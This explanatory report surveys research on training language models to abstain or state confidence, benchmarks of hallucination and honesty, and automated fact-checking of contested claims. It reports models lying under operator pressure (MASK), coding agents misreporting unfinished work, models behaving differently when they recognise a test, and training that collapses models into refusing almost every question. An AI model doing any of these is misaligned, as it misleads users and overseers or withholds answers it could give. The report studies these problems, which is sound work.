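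If the Brier penalty is used alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence, which scores better than an honest attempt at 60%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 1 point for a right answer, in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the model honestly reports its chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and report its real chance.

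Some other penalties that make it optimal to report true confidence would not work here. The logarithmic penalty, for example, is harsher. At p = 0.3, the expected reward would be 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the absurd answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0, would again earn more.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs to read with each question. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 37 percentage points after ordinary training for correctness and 3 after RLCR. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% after ordinary training and 62.1% after RLCR. On mathematics, the gap fell from 26 points to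 10.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the original model's confidence was off by 40 points on average. Ordinary training increased this error to 46 points, while RLCR reduced it to 21. An error of that size still makes the model's confidence a poor guide to whether to trust a date it gives.

Calibration is also a poor measure of how useful the confidence is. A model that was right 62% of the time and reported 62% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, RLCR's confidence scored 69 on the ranking measure from the checker tests, where guessing scores 50. A separate model, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, scored 66, with a calibration gap of 7 points. On unfamiliar questions,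 the separate model fell to 58, while RLCR scored 68.

### When training teaches a model to stop answering

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. Each result comes from only about 100 test questions.

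| Reward for "I don't know" | 2-billion-parameter Granite: right, wrong, abstained | 4-billion-parameter Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Qwen becomes gradually more cautious, as the theory would predict. Granite goes from almost never abstaining to abstaining on everything.

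*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) explains how this kind of collapse can happen. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and not answering scores 0, so that answering raises the model's expected score only above 82% confidence. Half the training questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 20% right. On average, answering earns 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. The model would average about 0.23 points per question if it answered only the easy ones, 0 if it never answered, and about −1.5 if it answered everything.

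Training should lead to the first of these policies. But the same parameters influence the choice to answer on every question, so large losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. The strength of the training signal on that choice is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of answering. This factor is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.001 at P = 0.001. Once the model almost always abstains, it hardly ever attempts an easy question, so it gets almost no evidence in training that answering would have been rewarded.

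Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should pull the trained model back. Che and colleagues proved that the same factor multiplies that pull, so the two forces weaken together. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.5 towards 0, so a developer watching only the reward would think the training was going well.

They reproduced the collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 test questions that the model could nearly always answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering but had not lost the information. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then partly recovered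 after more than 6,000.

A model collapses into always abstaining only if answering every question earns less, on average, than abstaining. Che and colleagues chose their mix of questions to meet that condition, but the medical results fit it too. Before training, Granite got 46.8% right and 53.2% wrong, for an average of −0.06, so always abstaining scored better once abstaining earned 0. Qwen averaged 0.35, more than the highest reward for abstaining.

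GRPO can cancel out the size of the penalty because it divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and the eighth is wrong. After the division, the wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the developer set the penalty at 1 or at 4.5, and a right answer in its place would score +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer once it is more than 50% confident, even with a penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 82%. This did not affect TruthRL because its penalty was already 1, and Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training questions were probably easy enough to prevent a collapse.

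A model can also fail to learn to abstain. Jha and colleagues gave Granite open-ended mathematics problems, and it initially answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never learned to do so, since training cannot reinforce a reply that the model almost never produces. After R-Tuning first taught it the reply, Granite abstained on 44% of problems with a reward of −0.5, but its right answers fell from 46% to 21%.

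### Two ways around the collapse

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, the reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty, and the operator applies a confidence threshold afterwards. The method differs from RLCR mainly in giving correctness more weight than calibration. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is nearly flat close to 0, so a model that is usually wrong and reports zero confidence earns little extra reward for a small improvement in accuracy. In their 7-billion-parameter run, the repaired model answered 98% of the easy questions. However, a small classifier read the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiment does not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

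Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep abstention in training and change the objective. Let S be the chance that the model solves a problem and E the chance that it gives a wrong answer. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) ln S + c ln(1 − E),

where c runs from 0 to 1 and sets how cautious the model should be. If the model always abstains, S is 0 and ln S is minus infinity, so total silence is the worst possible policy instead of a comfortable one. The slope of ln S is 1/S, which grows as S shrinks and offsets the fading signal that traps ordinary training. In practice the algorithm estimates S from a limited number of attempts, so it still needs an occasional right answer to learn from.

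GracefulRL trains one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Its right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points, a loss of at least one in seven, since at most 21% were right to begin with. The drop in errors was still worth that loss, and at every level of caution GracefulRL solved more problems with fewer errors than RLCR with a confidence threshold. Ordinary training with a reward of 0.4 for abstaining made a smaller model abstain on every training problem.

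The caution also carried over to other subjects. On a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography, the mathematics-trained model was better at abstaining when it should than a standard chat version of a similar model, but only when given the more cautious instructions.

### Abstention without training for it

A model may already contain the information it needs to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured how strongly each model favoured a first word that begins an answer over one that begins an abstention. This preference differed clearly between the two kinds of question, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that used signals from a few of the models' internal components chose correctly between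 answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

Developers might therefore be able to train a model purely for accuracy and leave abstention to a separate program. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026). They first pointed out that the usual comparisons are unfair. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5%. So they had every method answer the same share of questions and compared error rates among the answers given.

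By that measure, TruthRL beat the untrained model with a filter on its answers. Its advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which ordinary training for accuracy also achieves. TruthRL was no better than the filter at choosing when to abstain. When the filter used semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong. The untrained model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained.

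Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models with a simple right-or-wrong reward, then added a checker at the output layer that used a probe of the model's activations to withhold doubtful answers. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, the method's error rate was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. TruthRL had a very slightly lower error rate on the other two models.

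The separate filter has a clearer advantage in control, because an operator can make it stricter by changing one number, whereas TruthRL's caution is fixed once training ends. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 usually changed the share of questions it answered by less than five percentage points. But in the medical experiment, a similar change took Granite from never abstaining to always abstaining. A developer therefore can't rely on that reward to set a particular level of caution.

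Training for accuracy has a drawback too, since it often made the models' own confidence signals less reliable. The probe kept working because the researchers refitted it after training. A benefits office that bought a probe with one version of a model would need a new probe with each update.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also compared the two approaches in October, using Qwen3-14B and a small computing budget. They trained some copies of the model to abstain, and a separate selector to decide which of the original model's answers to release. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Varying how they trained the model itself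 brought no consistent gain, but they used only 504 training questions, so this is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve.

They then applied the same selector, unadjusted, to NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries. It released answers to 9.5% of the questions, and strict matching with the answer key marked 43% of those answers wrong. A partial review by hand found that some of the rejected answers were valid, but even after corrections the selector scored no better than a system that never answered.

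## How much more truthful have trained models become?

The training experiments described so far mostly used small models. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train much larger ones and rarely publish the rewards they use, so outsiders have to test the finished products. The fullest public record comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has run since November 2025.

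The first version of the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A grading model compares each reply with the key and would mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The model being tested cannot search the web and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

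Artificial Analysis reports two main figures besides accuracy:

- **Net score.** This is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100. This is the rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a penalty of 1, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. A model that never answers scores 0.
- **Hallucination rate.** This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

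The second figure is easy to misread. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 5 of its 95 answers are false.

### From 4.8 to 67

In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. GPT-5, in its high-reasoning setting, answered slightly more questions correctly than Opus (39% compared with 36%) but got about 49% wrong, for a net score of about −10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its greater accuracy.

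By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%. Of the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

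The table applies the same subtraction to earlier models. Its last column is the hallucination rate.

| Model and date of the score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all responses that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | about 49% |
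| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | about 57% |

The last row comes from a new 3,000-question version of the test, which replaced the original in October 2026. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to separate the models, fixed some that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 43 to 67 between the two Fable models probably understates the improvement.

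In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced the model that grades the answers, along with the graders for two other tests. Most models' scores on its overall index, which combines several tests, changed by less than a point.

None of these percentages is an error rate for everyday use. The questions are hard by design, and a chatbot with web search could look up many of the answers. Some of the remaining 12% may also be errors in the answer key. Repairs to the questions should have reduced that problem, but as models improve, faulty questions account for a larger share of the answers still marked wrong.

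### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can give fewer wrong answers by learning more facts or by abstaining more often when it doesn't know the answer. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 12%, while the hallucination rate rose slightly. If Opus had known the answers to 79% of the questions and kept its old hallucination rate of 48%, it would have answered about 10% wrong. Greater knowledge is therefore enough to explain the whole fall, though the comparison is rough because the questions changed.

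*Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, describes the same pattern. Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations.

A higher hallucination rate would not by itself show that Claude had become less candid. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 30 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. If further training teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, the rate rises to 75%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before. If it instead learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to get wrong, the rate falls to 25%, again with no change in its willingness to admit ignorance.

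A rate of 57% is also compatible with perfect calibration. Ignoring partial answers, Fable 5.2 got 79 right for every 12 it got wrong, so about 87% of its answers were right, compared with about 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that answered whenever it was more than 50% confident, which the net score rewards, could easily average 87% and still answer wrongly, rather than abstain, on most of the questions it didn't get right. Checking Fable 5.2's calibration would require knowing its confidence in each answer.

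Google's models offer better evidence of a change in guessing. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%. But the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40% with Gemini 3 Pro to 22% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the net score doubled. Since accuracy barely changed, nearly all of the gain came from guessing less often.

Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, went further, with hallucination rates of 4% on the new questions, the lowest of any models. Carbon clearly had less knowledge than Fable 5.2. If it had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, its low hallucination rate would have put its net score in the top three, but its score was lower than that. So it didn't answer at least a third of the questions correctly, and in about 96% of those cases it abstained or gave a partial answer. Gemini 3 Pro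 did that on only 4% of all questions, a difference that extra knowledge cannot explain.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 scores higher when a wrong answer loses 1 point. If the penalty were 3 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model with Carbon's hallucination rate would beat that with an accuracy of only 50%, because it would get 2% of the questions wrong and score 50 − 3 × 2 = 44. Fable 5.2 might do better if the question stated the higher penalty, since it could then abstain more. The claimant planning his working hours around a date would probably prefer the more cautious model, while someone collecting ideas to check later might prefer the one that gets more answers right.

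A low hallucination rate is not much of an achievement by itself. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate on the old version of the test in September 2026 was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably abstained on nearly everything. Carbon's 4% would be impressive only if its accuracy were also respectable, which is why the net score combines hallucination rate and accuracy.

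### How much of this is honesty training?

Public scores cannot isolate the effect of honesty training because they compare finished products. Between releases, a developer may change the model's size, its training text, its post-training and how long it reasons before answering. Isolating the effect requires training two copies of the same model, one with a reward for abstaining and one without, as in the TruthRL experiments. The two Gemini 3 models come closest to such a comparison because their accuracy is so similar, but their scores do not show which change in training made the newer one more cautious.

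Reasoning has only a small effect here. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from high to maximum increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67.

The test's instructions also make it harder to judge how much more truthful models have become. They tell the model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, which most users never do. A developer could train a model to abstain when told to be careful without changing its ordinary behaviour. GracefulRL, which has adjustable levels of caution, showed that training can separate a model's behaviour under such instructions from its ordinary behaviour.

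The AA-Omniscience test may have influenced training. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test, blamed earlier benchmarks for encouraging models to attempt every question, much as Kalai and colleagues had. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its overall index on accuracy in this test and 5% on avoiding hallucinations. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has some reason to discourage guessing, though accuracy counts for twice as much.

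That incentive also gives developers a reason to train on the published questions. When the new version came out, 86 models' scores on its public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. If models later do much better on the public questions, developers have probably trained on them.

### Summarising a supplied document

Newer models do not look better at summarising documents. Vectara runs a leaderboard on which each model summarises a document and Vectara's grounding checker, HHEM, checks for statements that the document does not support. On 22 October 2026, the newest models on the leaderboard had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

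This result does not contradict AA-Omniscience. Summarising requires a model to stay within the document, and knowing other facts can even hurt, because a grounding checker should reject a true addition that the document does not support. A model that knows more has more such facts to add, but it is unclear whether newer models add them often enough to explain their higher rates.

Longer responses could also be flagged more often, since each extra claim is another chance for a flag. A wordier model could therefore look less reliable even if its individual claims were just as accurate.

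The checker's errors also affect the score. If it wrongly flagged 5% of fully supported summaries, a model that never made a mistake would still have a hallucination rate of 5%. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the best of the newest models is less than one point, so it could easily come from false alarms. The gap between 5.6% and 19.2% is harder to explain that way, unless the checker is especially bad at judging the way some newer models write.

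AA-Omniscience also uses a model to mark the answers, but that model compares each reply with a short reference answer. Checking whether "28.0" matches "24.8" is much easier than checking whether a long document supports a page-long summary.

### OpenAI's moving figure

The hallucination rates that developers publish themselves are harder to interpret. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a rate of 4.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The rate had changed to 2% by the time the page was widely readable that afternoon, and was back to 4.2% by the next evening. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

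OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and how the company runs the test. That explanation is reasonable, but variation of that size can halve a rate of only a few percent. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini that OpenAI's system card, the technical report released with the model, did not give the number of test items. With 1,000 items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. With 200 items, the margin would be about 2.8 points, wide enough to include both published figures.

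The original figures imply that Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol, and the temporary ones imply about a fifth as often. It is therefore reasonably secure that Astra did better on OpenAI's own test, but not by how much. The 4.2% also cannot be compared with Carbon's 4%, because Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the responses that were not correct, and OpenAI may use a different denominator.

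### More accurate, but more honest?

All these tests compare a model's statements with an answer key or a document, so they measure whether the statements are true or supported by the document, not whether the model is honest. In 2025, Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues published the MASK benchmark, which is meant to measure honesty separately.

MASK first prompts a model about a fact in several neutral ways. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. MASK then prompts it about the same fact in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation. The reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, even if the reply is true.

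The chatbot whose operator profits when claimants miss the 1 July deadline has lied if it says "1 July" when asked neutrally but "1 April" when following the operator's instructions. If it says "1 April" both times, it is mistaken but honest. If it believes the deadline is 1 April but says "1 July" under pressure, it has lied even though its answer is correct, and an ordinary factual test would give that answer full marks.

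Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Under pressure, every model told the truth in fewer than half of the cases. The other replies included both lies and evasions. This matters when reading a MASK score, because if the score counts only lies, a model that refuses to discuss anything awkward will get a perfect score.

The finding applies to models from early 2025 and earlier. Since then, developers have reported improvement. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's spring 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Those measures covered made-up facts, questions with false premises, and attempts to pressure the model into giving way. The tests in the card also included MASK.

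The summary uses "truthfulness" to mean asserting only what one believes, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. A reader who missed this difference could take a good honesty score as evidence that the model's statements are correct.

Another test of honesty is whether a model accurately reports its own work, since it should have access to the relevant facts. An AI agent that has just written code can tell the user that everything works, or it can admit that it skipped part of the task. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's system card, puts the share of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap is large, but the models differ in capability as well as release date. Sonnet belongs to a less capable line than Fable, and a more capable agent finishes more of its tasks, so it has fewer failures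 to hide.

### Does good behaviour in a test carry over?

A model may behave more honestly when it recognises a test. Anthropic looked for this in transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. An investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected its behaviour.

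cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The awareness might have made the model more honest, less honest or neither.

A model's ability to recognise tests affects some results more than others. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't give a model facts it lacks, such as the heating value of coal coke, so Fable 5.2's 79% accuracy should be unaffected. Its willingness to abstain, or to admit that it skipped part of a task, could be different when it is working for an ordinary user.

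Honesty learned in one kind of situation may also fail to appear in another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on this test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, or on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

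The failure of direct training suggests that a model with a good score on an honesty benchmark may still be dishonest in other situations. A model trained on thousands of questions like those in AA-Omniscience might readily admit ignorance about coal coke and still tell users that broken code works. The success of the advice training suggests that developers can avoid this, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour Kutasov and colleagues tested. But seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

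Mythos 5.2 seems to be uneven in this way. Its twin, Fable 5.2, leads AA-Omniscience. But when teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 in tests of what it could contribute to biological research, Anthropic found it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It tended to overestimate how new minor variations on existing work were. It is much harder to write an answer key for the originality of an idea than for a date, and experts may disagree about the answer.

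## What does each approach do with contested claims?

A claim is contested when the available evidence is mixed or informed opinion is divided. The effect of minimum wages on employment is an example, and in early 2021 so was the origin of COVID-19. The heating value of coal coke is not contested, because it has one right answer that anyone can look up.

A checker with two labels has to label a contested claim supported or unsupported. A trained model can instead explain the disagreement in a few sentences, but its developer has to decide what counts as a good explanation and how to reward it.

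### Four verdicts instead of two

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Their annotators chose among four labels:

- **Supported.** The evidence backs the claim.
- **Refuted.** The evidence contradicts the claim, or makes it extremely unlikely. Nobody has published a denial that Shakira is Canadian, but so much is known about her that some sign of it would have turned up.
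- **Not enough evidence.** One claim was that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Annotators found no earlier one, but the records might simply not be online.
- **Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.** Sources disagree, or the claim is true but misleading. "Alice has never lost an election" belongs here if Alice has only ever run unopposed.

The last label mixes two problems that a later benchmark, *VeriTaS* (2026), scores separately on scales from −1 to 1, where 0 means full uncertainty. Alice's claim would score high for truth and low for context, while a disputed claim would score near 0 for truth.

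People do not always agree on the four labels either. When a second group of annotators relabelled 100 claims, their agreement with the first group was κ = 0.619. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Schlichtkrull and colleagues put chance agreement at 25% because there are four labels. A κ of 0.619 means that the two groups agreed on about 71% of the claims, since (0.714 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.619. But about 60% of the claims in the dataset are refuted, so two people labelling at random in the dataset's proportions would agree more than 25% of the time. A version of κ that allows for this gives 0.503.

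Only 6% to 8% of the claims are labeled "conflicting", so annotators could disagree about most of the conflicting claims and still agree well overall. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also warn that the labels reflect only the evidence their annotators found, and that the dataset is not meant for automated content moderation.

### Models that pick a side

Xu (2026, *Cherry-pick Override*) tested whether language models use the "conflicting" label when it is available. Each model received a claim and the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so it could not miss one side through a bad search. Xu listed four situations that call for "conflicting", instructed the models not to turn a mixed case into a refutation, and gave three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting".

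A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of 150 claims with that label (18.7%). Four newer models working alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. When Xu removed that label, leaving three, the panel chose one of those two verdicts on 88.7% of the claims, and a checker with only two labels has even fewer options.

One of the claims was "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people, but it also included a warning that wearing an N-95 mask for a long time could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. That answer is defensible, since too much carbon dioxide is not the same as too little oxygen, but a one-word verdict leaves out a warning that a patient with lung disease would want to know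 about.

The panel's confidence was little help in finding cases where the panel wrongly chose a side. Its confidence averaged 90% in those cases and 93% when it rightly chose a side.

Xu then asked the four newer models, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence contained material on both sides, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen one, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. These two models could therefore often identify the conflict when asked about it, but this does not show that they had detected it while reaching their verdicts. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their results are inconclusive.

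The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often each model chose a side on the conflicting claims.

| Model | Full instructions | Only a short definition of each label | Full instructions, after listing the evidence for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

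Listing the evidence first helped three of the four models, but it had mixed effects on GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra chose a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also wrongly labeled 11 more of the 100 claims with one-sided evidence as "conflicting". When it still chose a side on a conflicting claim, it had usually listed the opposing evidence first.

Voting can also hide a conflict. One claim was that waving the British flag will get a person arrested. According to the evidence, it generally won't, but police in Northern Ireland have treated some flag displays as a public-order matter. One of the panel's three models answered "conflicting", and the other two outvoted it. About half of the panel's mistakes happened this way. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide the answer cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10%, but lowered the panel's accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

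Xu found a similar reluctance to answer "not enough evidence", with the four newer models choosing a side on 9% to 29% of the claims. This may be because developers' scoring rewards guessing, which is how Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination, but Xu did not test this.

All these rates treat AVeriTeC's labels as correct, but the labels are questionable for claims with conflicting evidence. Xu planned a human review but completed only a trial, in which two people labelled 20 claims and agreed on 10. On the simpler question of whether the evidence conflicted, they agreed on 15, all of which both judged not conflicting. One person marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common. Because both marked so few, chance alone would have produced 78% agreement, so their 75% gives a κ of −0.14, slightly worse than chance. It is hard to blame a model for missing this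 category when two careful readers did not agree on any claim that belonged in it.

### Weighing the evidence

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, try to settle the conflict instead of reporting it. A language model judges whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. It also scores each piece from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, how well its details match, how reliable its source is and how much it adds. CoVer averages the four scores for each piece, adds up the averages on each side, and takes the side with the larger total.

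For the mask claim, two good pieces of refuting evidence might score 0.9 and 0.8, and the warning about lung patients 0.6. The refuting side would total 1.7 against 0.6, so CoVer would discard the warning. It then makes further model calls to check whether the stronger evidence settles the claim. If the two sides tie, or the evidence is insufficient, CoVer returns "refuted".

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, uses the opposite rule. Its fact-checkers mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and mark ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims true. CoVer's rule avoids endorsing a claim without good support, while NewsBench's avoids penalising a model for taking a defensible position. But an evenly disputed claim would be marked false under CoVer's rule and true under NewsBench's, and a user would not learn from either verdict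 that people disagree about it.

The main test of CoVer used 33,686 posts from the social network X that had attracted opposing Community Notes. Community Notes are short comments by users on whether a post is misleading, which other users rate as helpful or not. CoVer judged 86.0% of the posts correctly, but a program that answered "refuted" every time would have judged 81.5% correctly. CoVer's balanced accuracy was 64.5%, and four of the five main rival systems did better, the best of them reaching 76.1%. CoVer was far ahead at choosing which of the competing notes to prioritise, where it was right 88.5% of the time and the best of those five rivals 64.5%.

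"Right" here means in line with the users' ratings. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators judge 500 cases, and the annotators' majority verdict matched the ratings in 94.2% of them, but the researchers concede that crowd consensus is not the same as truth and that organised groups can manipulate it. Many of the disputes were about whether a post needed correcting, rather than about facts. In about a third of the cases two of the researchers examined by hand, the opposing note argued that the post didn't need a correction, for example because it was satire or opinion.

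### How far human fact-checkers agree

There would be little point in training a program to match professional fact-checkers if they routinely contradicted one another. In an early draft of a study, Chloe Lim counted 14 of 70 statements as having received completely opposite ratings from two American outlets, and headlines announced that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true. Lim found these 14 cases only by splitting each outlet's scale in half and treating everything on one side as true and everything on the other as false. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, replied that no statement had been rated fully true by one outlet and fully false by the other.

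The published version of *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that only about one statement in ten was checked by both of the outlets it compared. The outlets agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in between. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) puts the overall agreement in Lim's study at 49 of 77 shared checks, and reports agreement on 97 of 142 for five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election.

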